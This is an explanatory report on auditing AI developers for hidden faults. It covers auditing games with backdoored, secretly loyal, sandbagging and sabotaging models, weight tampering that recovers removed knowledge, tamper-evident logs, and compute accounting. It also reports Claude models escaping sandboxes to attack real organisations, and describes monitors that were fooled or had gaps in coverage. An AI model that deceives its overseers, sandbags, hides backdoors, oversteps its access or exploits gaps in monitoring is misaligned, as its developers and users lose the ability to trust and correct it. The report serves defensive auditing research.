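An audit would be harder than this test because the auditor wouldn't know that one of two models was bad, and might not have a clean model for comparison. The models in the test were also far smaller than frontier models. The poisoned language models had 190 million parameters, and the adapters modified a model with 800 million. An auditor of OpenAI who used Astra would also be relying on a tool supplied by the audited company. For now, this kind of reading could suggest which weights to examine first,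 but finding nothing would be very weak evidence that a model is clean.

### Making a reading more reliable

The most useful improvement is for auditors to compute the activations themselves. They load the file whose hash the developer published and run it with their own recording software, preferably on a computer the developer doesn't control. This prevents the developer from selecting or altering the recording. Showing that customers use the same file still requires the separate tests on live answers.

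If the weights can't leave the developer's premises, the auditor can at least bring the software and choose the prompts on the day of the audit. The auditor can also feed some recorded activations back into the later layers and check that they produce the recorded answer. A mismatch would reveal a faulty or altered recording, but a consistent recording from the wrong model would pass this check.

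Next, the auditor should test each important reading by intervening in the model. If a probe seems to detect deception along a direction *w*, the auditor can remove that part of the activations while the model runs:

*h*_new = *h* − (*w*·*h* / *w*·*w*) *w*

If *w* matters to the behaviour, the deceptive answers should change. The auditor should repeat the test with random directions, because any large disturbance can change an answer. If only *w* has the predicted effect, the probe has found something the model uses, rather than something that only accompanies deception. An auditor can't run this test on a file of recorded activations, which is a strong reason to insist on being able to run the model.

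The auditor can also alter the weights to see what capabilities appear. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared five ways of attacking a model through its prompts with six ways of tampering with its weights or activations. They tested these attacks on 65 versions of Llama 3 8B, 64 of which they had made using eight methods for removing dangerous knowledge of biology.

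The most successful removal method cut the model's score on a multiple-choice biology test from 70% to 26%, about chance. The best prompt attack raised the score only to 28%, so a black-box auditor would probably have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Tampering raised it to 66%. In 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two fine-tuning methods recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack, and in 60 it recovered at least as much as a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute. Fine-tuning took at most 16 steps and 128 examples, so the models had probably kept the knowledge.

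Fine-tuning can therefore give a cautious estimate of what future prompt attacks might extract, though Che and colleagues tested only relatives of one model. It is less useful for distinguishing a careless developer from a careful one. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, including some with special defences. At least one kind made every model far more willing to answer harmful requests, with little loss of general ability. An auditor who gets the same result from a frontier model learns what the model can do without its safeguards, but not that its developer hid anything.

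These experiments recovered abilities and willingness that the researchers already knew to look for. A hidden loyalty or an unknown trigger may not surface unless the auditor fine-tunes on something related to it. Further training can also make a backdoor harder to detect. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment on sleeper agents in which training against bad behaviour had this effect. The auditor should therefore take all other readings first, and fine-tune only a copy of the model.

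## Measuring how often an audit finds a planted fault

Researchers measure how well a whole audit works with a *planted-fault exercise*, which papers call an auditing game. The success rate of a single scanner or probe is a poor guide to this, because auditors choose among many tools, follow false leads and run out of time. In the exercise, one team trains a model to have a fault. Another team investigates the model without knowing what the fault is, and the first team then marks its answer. When teams repeat this with many faults, the share that the auditors find estimates their *detection rate*, *d*, for faults of that kind.

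### Four teams and one hidden objective

Developers train language models partly with a *reward model*, a second model that scores their answers. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They used made-up documents to teach a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku about all 52, and trained it to exploit 47. It exploited the other five too, so it had apparently learned to do whatever it believed reward models rated highly. The researchers also trained it never to admit this.

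Four teams then investigated the model, with different levels of access to it and its training data. To win, a team had to explain that the model was exploiting errors in reward models, and list those errors. The three teams with a representative sample of the training data won, and the fourth, which had no training data, failed.

The winners succeeded by finding the few training documents that described the errors. One researcher on the best team found them in 90 minutes by searching the features of a sparse autoencoder. Marks and colleagues later found that searching the training data by meaning worked just as well. The autoencoder did better when the search started from a symptom, such as an omelette recipe with chocolate in it. Searching by meaning returned only other recipes, while the features active as the model wrote the recipe included some about reward models' errors. So the exercise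 is better evidence for giving auditors training data than for any particular tool. Even that lesson may not fully apply to real faults, which may have no small set of documents that explains them.

People can attempt an exercise only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that attempted the same exercise repeatedly. It succeeded 13% of the time on its own, and 42% when the researchers ran many copies and pooled their findings. If the copies had succeeded or failed independently, just four would have had a 43% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.87⁴). The copies therefore probably tended to fail in the same ways, or the pooling lost correct answers. Both figures may be too high, since Anthropic used this exercise to develop the agent.

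### What a clean result is worth

Suppose that before an audit there is a probability *p* that the model has a certain fault. If the audit finds nothing, and auditors never raise false alarms, the probability becomes:

*P*(fault, given a clean result) = *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

If *p* is 5%, a detection rate of 75% lowers the risk to about 1.3%, and a detection rate of 10% lowers it only to about 4.5%.

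Three successes in four suggest a detection rate of 75%, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 19% to 99%. A clean result would lower a 5% risk only to 4.1% if the true rate were 19%, but to about 0.05% if it were 99%. The interval accounts only for chance differences among teams. All four audited the same model, so their results can't show how *d* varies from one fault to another.

### Comparing tools on 56 models

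Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models to compare auditing tools on many faults. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour either with documents that describe it or with example conversations that show it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method.

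An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| What the agent could do | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat with the model | 35.5% |
| Chat, and steer the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, and read conversations collected by Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
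| Chat, and write the start of the model's answers, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat, and have the model write the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat, and have the model continue plain text outside a conversation, with a helper model | 58.0% |

The three best tools are all black-box. Most of their advantage came from the helper model, which wrote a wide range of prompts for each technique. Without it, the same techniques did no better than chat, partly because the agent neglected them. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the agent never used it.

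Some white-box tools helped with particular faults. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent recognised one model's hidden scepticism about AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 using chat alone. Two of the black-box tools raised this to 15 of 16. Steering the models towards honesty made the agent less effective because they often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on those.

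Steering has since improved. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that an agent with a new honesty-steering tool found 83–91% of the behaviours that Sheshadri and colleagues had planted with documents, compared with 42–44% without steering. The best black-box tool had reached 83–87% on the same models, so the two approaches are now about equal for these faults. The experiment didn't include the models trained on example conversations, which are harder to audit.

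The agent's success depended as much on how the researchers planted the fault as on the tools. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that learned the fault from documents and had the milder training against confession. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on models that learned the fault from conversations and had the stronger training, and on those models no tool beat plain chat by more than about two percentage points.

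Success also depended on the behaviour. With chat alone, the agent detected a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but detected a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17. An average detection rate can therefore mislead. If auditors always find half of all kinds of fault and never find the other half, their average is 50%, and a clean result lowers a 5% risk to about 2.6%. But all of the remaining risk comes from faults that another audit of the same kind would also miss. An auditor who reports on secret loyalties should quote a detection rate for that kind of fault.

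These success rates are generous because an auditor can get credit for a list of ten guesses without reaching a conclusion. They may also be unfair to auditors, who can hardly be blamed for missing a fault that rarely appears. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that only seven of the 13 AuditBench models it checked showed their planted behaviour on more than half of suitable prompts and clearly more often than the ordinary Qwen3-14B. The paper's own audit method, based on fine-tuning, worked on all seven.

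Prasanna, Tay and Westover tested a more indirect method in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026). They trained a clean "student" model on a suspect model's answers to ordinary questions, hoping it would learn the suspect's secret without learning to hide it. On 14 AuditBench models, the suspects confessed in 22% of answers to direct questions, and their students confessed in 65% at their peak. An AI auditor that read three random answers identified at least the topic of the secret 78% of the time when the answers came from students and 38% when they came from suspects. The gains were much smaller when the student came from a different base model or the suspect had the stronger training against confession. For a frontier audit, the best student would probably be an early checkpoint of the same model, which only the developer can supply.

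### What the auditor already suspects

Lamerton and Roger tested how much it helps an auditor to know what to look for. They trained Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to be secretly loyal to one politician. The models encouraged harmful acts when a user with extreme views wanted to help that politician, and otherwise behaved normally. The researchers used five questioning techniques and varied the prompts in them to reflect how much the auditor knew.

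| What the auditor knows | Best result for any technique and model |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The conditions that activate this loyalty, but not whom it favours | 0% |
| Whom the loyalty favours, but not what activates it | 17% |

Each result comes from only 30 answers, and zero out of 30 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. But at each of the first three levels of knowledge, all five techniques scored zero on all seven trained models, for a total of 1,050 answers per level.

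The 17% is a share of answers, so it isn't a detection rate for a whole audit. If each answer had a 17% chance of revealing the loyalty, 30 answers would almost certainly include at least one that did. The auditor would still have to tell it apart from invented ones, because models often make up secret loyalties under this kind of questioning. In the study, an AI judge that knew which loyalty to look for flagged 106 answers, but Lamerton and Roger confirmed only 71.

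Even an auditor who knows everything about the loyalty needs a comparison. Given both the politician's name and the activating conditions, Petri drew out the behaviour in 40–50% of conversations with the three main models, but it also got loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations with the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model. To separate loyalty from a general tendency to please, the researchers repeated their questions with other politicians' names. The 7-billion-parameter model showed loyalty in 18% of answers about the right politician and 4–8% of answers about the others.

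Reading the training data worked better and did not require the auditor to suspect any politician. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated 100 random training conversations for how concerning they looked. When one conversation in eight was poisoned, seven received the worst rating, and five of those were poisoned. When one in 32 was poisoned, three received the worst rating, and one of those was poisoned. Samples of 100 would contain about 12 poisoned conversations at the higher rate and about three at the lower, so most poisoned conversations did not receive the worst rating, but finding one is enough to start an investigation. As in the exercise by Marks and colleagues, access to training data mattered more than clever questioning. An auditor gets this benefit only if the developer hands over the part of the data that contains the poison.

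### False alarms

An audit exercise needs clean models as well as faulty ones, because an auditor who flags every model will catch every planted fault without being able to tell the two apart. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the UK AI Security Institute, included both. It examined *sandbagging*, in which a model hides its abilities during tests. The auditors received five models, two of which sandbagged, and had to estimate the probability that each one did. An estimate counted as correct if it was at least 90% for a sandbagger or at most 50% for a clean model.

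In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours and could question the models and read their activations, but not train them. They judged one of the five models correctly. They flagged all three clean models and named one of the sandbaggers as the only model fit for deployment. A probe for deception had correctly flagged that sandbagger, but the auditors didn't trust it enough to act on it, partly because probes also reacted to harmless behaviors in other models.

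The auditors' expectations also misled them about one clean model, which was in effect their own trusted reference model made to look larger than it was. They expected a model of that size to do better, so they put the chance that it was sandbagging at 95%. The rules rewarded extreme estimates, so they were probably less than 95% sure.

In the second phase, they had 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models. They fine-tuned a model on one correct answer to a test question and checked whether its score jumped. This exposed the sandbagger they had missed and cleared one clean model. But they didn't have time to try it on the kind of task where the other sandbagger was hiding its ability, and they wrongly cleared that model. They finished with two out of five. Later analysis suggested the same technique would have caught the other sandbagger.

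Permission to train the model was the most helpful kind of access. Training is more reliable for showing what a model can do than for proving that it was hiding something, because it also raised some clean models' scores, one of them by 10 percentage points on a set of hard science questions.

With a false-alarm rate *f*, the probability after a clean result becomes:

*P*(fault, given a clean result) = *p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*))

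In the second phase, the auditors flagged one of two sandbaggers and two of three clean models, so *d* was 1/2 and *f* was 2/3. If those were the true rates, a clean result would raise a 5% prior risk to about 7%. Taylor and colleagues warn that their exercise is too small to estimate detection rates, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that a high detection rate means little unless the false-alarm rate is also known. The false-alarm rate matters just as much when auditors flag a model. With a prior risk of 5%, a detection rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, only about 28% of flagged models have the fault.

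Anthropic's procedure for auditing models before release did much better on an easier task. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, but didn't train them to conceal it. They mixed these with two clean models. Petri generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor who had two hours to judge the results classified all five models correctly.

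Petri's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor found clear evidence against the other two, which the averages had hidden, by reading the individual conversations with the worst scores. An agent's detection rate may therefore understate what an agent and a person can find together. The auditor was Sam Bowman, a co-author of the study who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, so the result may not hold for an outsider with less experience of the company's models.

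### How a developer's fault might differ

A developer with months to prepare might hide a fault better than a research team does, and these exercises would then overstate *d*. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that they planted behaviours through narrow fine-tuning, which leaves traces that a fault acquired more gradually might not leave. Prasanna and colleagues add that no existing test model reliably evades audits by working out when to behave well, as a capable deceptive model might.

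The exercises could also understate *d*. Taylor and colleagues point out that their hiding team trained the models directly to sandbag, which resembles what a malicious developer would do but may make the models harder to detect than ones that learn to sandbag by accident. Their auditors also knew nothing about how the models had been trained and were not allowed to work out which original model each one came from. A well-placed outside auditor might not face these restrictions.

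The best way to answer the objection is to tell the hiding team how the audit works. The sandbagging exercise shows how much this can matter. In a trial round, the hiding team made only a token effort. The auditors caught one of the two sandbagging models, became moderately suspicious of the other and raised no false alarms on three clean models. In the final round, the hiding team prepared for the audit methods it expected, and the auditors did worse than chance. A developer seriously trying to hide a fault would be at least as well prepared.

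Even in the final round, the rules didn't allow the hiding team to train its models against white-box detectors, so the probe's partial success doesn't show that it would work against a developer who did. An informed hiding team is also only a few researchers with limited time. The detection rate from its exercise is probably too high for faults that a determined company hides and too low for honest mistakes. Auditors should therefore run exercises with both informed and uninformed hiding teams and report the rate that fits the claim they are making.

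A further difference, which matters more when the developer controls the evidence, is that the auditors in all these exercises examined the model that contained the fault. If there is only an 80% chance that the inspected model is the one customers use, a detection rate of 75% falls to 60%, because an auditor can't find a fault in a model that doesn't have it. The three winning teams in the exercise by Marks and colleagues also had a representative sample of the training data, which a dishonest developer would not provide.

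A convincing estimate would also need many more faults. To estimate a detection rate near 75% to within about 10 percentage points, auditors would have to examine around 72 models with different faults, plus enough clean ones to measure false alarms. The two phases of the final sandbagging round took 240 person-hours for five models. At that pace, the 72 faulty models alone would take about 3,500 person-hours, so auditors would probably have to give most of the models to AI agents and have people examine a random sample.

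## Checking logs and training records for changes and gaps

In two of the planted-fault exercises, access to training data helped auditors more than any single tool did. A real developer's training records and logs could be just as useful, but only if nobody changed them afterwards (*integrity*) and nothing material is missing (*completeness*). *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a similar distinction in financial auditing, where an international standard separates occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (the records contain every event). AI auditors need to separate integrity from completeness because cryptography can do much to protect the first but very little to ensure the second.

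### Hash chains

A single hash works badly for a log, because the log keeps growing and every new line changes the hash of the file. A *hash chain* solves this by making each entry's hash depend on the one before it:

*hᵢ* = *H*(*eᵢ*, *hᵢ₋₁*)

Here *eᵢ* is the text of entry *i* and *H* is a hash function. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple version that uses SHA-256 and puts the fixed word "GENESIS" where the first entry's previous hash would go. A log with three entries might look like this, with made-up hashes of four characters:

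| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 Engineer loads checkpoint 41 | GENESIS | a3f1 |
| 2 | 09:05 Engineer turns safety filter off | a3f1 | 7c20 |
| 3 | 09:40 Engineer turns safety filter on | 7c20 | e95b |

Suppose someone later changes 09:05 to 09:35, so that the filter seems to have been off for only five minutes. The hash of entry 2 no longer matches the 7c20 in entry 3. If someone deletes entry 2 instead, entry 3 still refers to 7c20, but the entry before it has the hash a3f1. In both cases the auditor's software recomputes the chain from the top and finds the break.

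The chain gives much less protection against the people who run the log. They can change entry 2, recompute every later hash and produce an unbroken chain. They can also delete entry 3, because the first two entries form a valid chain by themselves. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening AI-assisted genetic design, acknowledges that the system's log has this weakness as long as one administrator controls both the log and the software that checks it.

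The remedy is for someone outside the company to hold the latest hash. If the auditor received e95b at 10:00 and the operator later rewrites or deletes any of the first three entries, the chain will no longer have e95b at entry 3. The operator can still rewrite entries added since it last handed over a hash, so a company that hands one over hourly has up to an hour to cheat. The outside party could be the auditor, a timestamping service or a public log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) gives the example of Certificate Transparency, a public append-only log of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. It also cautions that if the operator runs the append-only log, people still have to trust the operator.

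Logs of this kind usually arrange the hashes in a tree. The software hashes the entries in pairs, then does the same with the results until one hash remains. In a log of a million entries, the operator can prove that an entry is covered by the final hash by supplying about 20 other hashes, since 2²⁰ is slightly over a million. A developer can therefore show an auditor one entry without revealing the whole log.

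If Volkswagen had kept its engineering documents in such a log, with the latest hash held elsewhere, investigators would have known at once that thousands were missing. But an auditor can't use a chain or a tree to check whether an entry was true when someone wrote it. And if the engineer turned off the filter while the logging software wasn't running, the log would contain no entry for it, and every hash would still match. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which presents a tamper-evident log for AI agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. When AI agents operate the systems that write the logs, developers must also protect the logs from those agents. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, therefore urges developers to treat recording systems as security-critical infrastructure.

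### Events that nobody recorded

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a gap of this kind. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological-weapons misuse did not run on its platforms for collecting human feedback, where about 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, and the affected traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms".

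An auditor who examined only the filter's log would have found nothing wrong with it. But the raw transcripts still existed, so the auditor could have compared the number of exchanges on each platform with the number of filter decisions on record. The feedback platforms would have shown 133 million exchanges and no filter decisions. An auditor can make this comparison only for platforms they know exist, so they should get the list of platforms from somewhere other than the safety team, such as the billing system.

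Zhao turns this kind of comparison into a general rule. An auditor can accept a company's claim that it logs every external action only after checking the log against an independent record that no such action can bypass, and checking that record against the log. The paper illustrates this with an invented firm whose AI agent sends emails. The firm requires a person to approve each external email with an attachment before the agent sends it. Three systems keep records: the agent, a server that issues approvals, and a mail gateway through which every outgoing email passes.

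In one case, the gateway delivered an email and the agent's log contained a click on "confirm" in its own chat window, but the server held no approval. If the server's log for that period is complete, this one email contradicts the claim, even if many other records are missing. For a second email, the firm had lost the server's log while moving its storage, so the auditor couldn't tell whether it had been approved. To support the claim, the auditor would have to find a server approval for every email the gateway delivered. Refuting a claim like this therefore takes much less evidence than supporting it. An auditor with no independent record should call the claim undecidable instead of reporting no exceptions.

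*Hearsay* (2026) applies the same idea to a *harness*, the software that lets a model act as an agent. A separate process records every request the harness sends to the model and every reply. One check finds omissions by listing what appears in this second record but not in the harness's own. A reverse check finds inventions and rewrites. The second record is mostly the agent's own words, though, so it can prove that the agent wrote something but not that it was true.

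The method assumes that the harness's records may be unreliable. If the developer itself may be falsifying records, it could also run the second recorder, so the independent record has to come from another organisation. The company that rents out the chips has bills, the electricity supplier has meter readings, and large customers may keep copies of what they sent and received. Each of these records covers only part of the developer's activity, but the developer can't secretly edit any of them.

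A legal duty to keep logs won't necessarily provide this. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events, starting in December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. But as Zhao points out, the article doesn't specify which records would settle any particular claim.

### A search that missed an incident

A search through records can also be incomplete even when the records themselves are intact and complete. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during hacking tests and broken into the systems of three organisations, although the models were supposed to have no internet access. Anthropic had found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have got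 online.

That list of transcripts was incomplete. Anthropic later explained that it had relied on AI agents for the search because there was so much material and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked a real target.

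Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many as before, including many from tests unrelated to hacking. It first flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

Anthropic had all the transcripts, but the first search failed because the company was wrong about which ones mattered, a mistake that required no concealment. The mistake came to light when Anthropic's staff had to gather the material for an outsider; METR had not found it. An auditor can therefore ask for a complete inventory before requesting any particular file, and ask how staff decided where to look.

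The second search is much better evidence, but its success with the four known incidents is only weak evidence that it would find unknown ones. A search that catches each incident only half the time would find all four about 6% of the time, and the staff who designed this one already knew what those four looked like. Anthropic also used its own model as the reader in the second stage. In separate tests, Anthropic found that some of its new monitors would have missed the worst of the incidents because the attacking model's written reasoning persuaded them that it was in a simulation.

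An outside auditor could measure how well such a search works by slipping in transcripts with planted incidents and counting how many it finds. Reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts is less useful for finding something that happened only four times. If the auditor read 3,000 of them and found no incident, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, or about 470,000 incidents among the 472 million transcripts that the first stage did not flag.

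### The share of activity that monitors cover

A company that reports no incidents should also report how much of its activity it monitored. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) set out to estimate this for the AI agents OpenAI uses internally, as the monitoring stood on 21 July. Constantin (2026) reports in *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* that between 75% and 94% of agent traffic from OpenAI's strongest models was eligible for monitoring. The share was 99.2% for the company's internal Codex coding agents.

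The monitor could read only eligible traffic, so it couldn't have reviewed the other 6% to 25% of the strongest models' traffic. The evaluators couldn't narrow that range even with access to OpenAI's internal code. To calculate such a share, an auditor needs a total that doesn't come from the monitor, such as a count of all requests recorded by the servers that run the models.

The unmonitored traffic may also differ from the rest. If unusual projects are more likely to bypass the standard software, the unmonitored 6% could contain most of the incidents. An auditor should ask what that traffic consists of before treating 94% coverage as nearly complete.

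### Re-running parts of the training

Training records raise the same problems, with one advantage: an auditor can repeat some of the work they describe. Jia and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). While training a model, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals, along with the data and settings it used between them. The auditor loads one checkpoint, trains on the recorded data and compares the result with the next checkpoint. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) gives the condition for a valid record, which must hold at every step:

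*d*(*Wᵢ₊₁*, *g*(*Wᵢ*, *xᵢ*)) ≤ *ε*

*Wᵢ* is a checkpoint, *xᵢ* is the data used after it, *g* is the training procedure, *d* measures the distance between two sets of weights, and *ε* is the tolerance. Suppose a model has a single weight. The auditor's re-run ends at 0.481, and the developer's checkpoint holds 0.482. The step passes because the difference of 0.001 is within a tolerance of 0.002, which allows for rounding differences between runs.

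Jia and colleagues designed the method for disputes over who trained a model and for customers who pay someone else to train one. A dishonest trainer can sometimes produce a record that passes the check without doing the training it describes. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites a finding of "systemic vulnerabilities" in the method and says that fixing them will probably require a better understanding of how training works. A record can also list different data from what the developer used, which is the more serious weakness for an auditor looking for poisoned examples.

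*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes ways to check the training data directly. The developer commits in advance to the random numbers that training will use, which leaves less room to adjust the run afterwards. Another check relies on a model temporarily doing unusually well on examples it has just seen. If the record places a document just before checkpoint 40, the model should predict that document better at checkpoint 40 than its general ability would explain. In the paper's experiments, these checks caught every attack on proof-of-learning published by then.

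This works well for confirming that listed documents were used, but it is harder to apply to documents missing from the list, because the auditor doesn't know which ones to test for. Re-running a segment of training can expose unlisted documents, since they would normally have changed the weights, but only if the difference exceeds the tolerance.

### How many segments to check

Repeating a whole training run would be far too expensive, so the auditor has to choose segments at random. The developer must first commit to all the checkpoints and data, or it could repair the chosen segments before handing them over. If a share *f* of the segments is false and the auditor re-runs *s* of them, the chance of hitting at least one false segment is:

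*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)ˢ

Suppose the developer divides the training run into 10,000 segments and the auditor re-runs 300 of them at random, using about 3% of the original compute. If 1% of the segments are false, the auditor has about a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If only one segment is false, the chance is about 3% (1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰). For a 95% chance of finding it, the auditor would need to re-run almost the whole training run, or 9,500 segments.

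These numbers also hold only if re-running a false segment always exposes it. Judging by them, spot checks are good at catching wholesale misstatements, such as a company claiming to have removed dangerous biology texts from its data when it left most of them in, but they are bad at catching a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne cite experiments in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. That many documents could fit into a few segments, perhaps one.

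An auditor can improve the odds of catching a false record by checking some training stages more heavily than others. Some of the later stages that shape a model's behaviour use much less computing than the first long run, so the auditor could repeat all of a short one and sample the rest. But if the developer honestly listed the poisoned documents, every re-run would match the record, and someone would still have to read the data and recognise the poison.

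The re-run also needs a computer that the developer doesn't control. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes using a data centre that both sides trust. Arranging one may be as hard as paying for the computing. A cryptographic proof covering every step would remove the need for sampling, but it would take much more computing.

### Accounting for the chips

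A developer could pass all these checks and still have trained a second model that appears in no record. Compute accounting, the tally of chip use that AAL-3 audits rely on, is meant to expose such a model. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) laid the groundwork by proposing a way to verify rules on large training runs. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the weights in their memory, and inspectors would sample chips and ask for the training records that explain each copy. Inspectors would also track chip sales so that nobody could secretly build up a large stock.

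The sampling formula also applies here. If a secret run takes up 1% of the chips' time, 300 copies saved at random will include at least one from it about 95% of the time.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes the accounting step, in which the developer provides verified records of every job, shows that no job belongs to a forbidden run, and shows that the jobs add up to the full capacity of its data centres. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, or 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. It declares 5 million for training a new model, 1.5 million for serving customers and 300,000 for maintenance and idle time. That leaves 400,000 chip-hours to explain.

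The accounts are only as good as the rules about what to count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) objects to earlier recommendations that let developers leave out repeated computations, abandoned branches and anything other than end-to-end training, arguing that developers could use these exclusions to keep large parts of their work from oversight.

Records of 7.2 million chip-hours that are accurate to 1% could still miss 72,000 chip-hours, equal to 100 chips running for a month. That is too little to train a frontier model from scratch, but it may well be enough to add a secret loyalty to an existing one.

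Outsiders have begun to produce figures that could help check the totals. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how it estimates the computing power that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI each use, which differs from what they own because some developers rent most of their chips. Such an estimate could expose a company that left a whole data centre out of its totals, but it can't show what any particular chip was doing.

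Companies have begun to publish their own figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures, covering how much AI research AI does itself, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic produced the accompanying snapshot itself, but plans to have embedded evaluators from several organisations monitor such figures. The evaluators would need the usage records as well as the totals, because a secret job could be logged under an innocuous heading such as "research".

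An alternative is to limit what chips can do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests dividing chips into small groups with slow connections between them. Large training runs need fast connections, so inspectors could worry less about what those groups were computing.

### Interviews, whistleblowers and unannounced visits

An unannounced visit lets an auditor compare the company's records with what its chips are running. The auditor might pick 50 chips at random, ask the operators what each is running and look for those jobs in the company's register. If a secret job occupies 1% of the chips, the sample will include at least one of them about 39% of the time. Staff could stop the job before the auditor reaches the chips, so the auditor should also copy the power readings for the previous few hours. An embedded evaluator, who already works in the building,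 may find such a check easier to arrange. An auditor can't learn much from a visit about jobs on rented chips in another country, or about work that finished last month.

Interviews are particularly useful for checking whether records are complete, because people can remember work that finished long ago. An engineer may mention a training run or a discarded test result that the auditor had no reason to ask about. The auditor can separately ask several people the same open question, such as which models they worked on last quarter, and compare their answers with the company's list of models.

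Interviews are more useful when more people know what the developer is hiding. Suppose each person who knows about an undeclared run has a 10% chance of mentioning it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person mentions it is 88% if 20 people know, but 19% if only two do. So interviews are more likely to expose a large project than a backdoor that two executives arranged between themselves. They are also less likely to work if a manager has told everyone what to say, because the answers are then no longer independent.

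One employee can still be enough to reveal what a company is hiding. In August 2015, a Volkswagen employee disobeyed supervisors and gave California's regulator an explanation that the company had withheld for more than a year. But employees who speak to outsiders risk their jobs, and a dispute at OpenAI has made AI researchers more aware of that risk.

On 1 October 2026, Sinkewicz's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dismissed members of its safety team accused of passing confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) names them as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni and gives both sides' accounts.

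OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no further details.

The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak wrote that the company told him it had dismissed him because of how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a break-in by its AI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details before sharing material, and that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had discouraged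 staff from speaking freely about safety.

Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what the three shared and which rules applied. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a rule on sensitive information while doing work that the company assigned. Either way, much of the damage to an audit is the same, because colleagues who don't know what the rules allowed are likely to say less. If the chance that each of those 20 people mentions the undeclared run drops from 10% to 2%, the auditor's chance of hearing about it drops from 88% to 33%.

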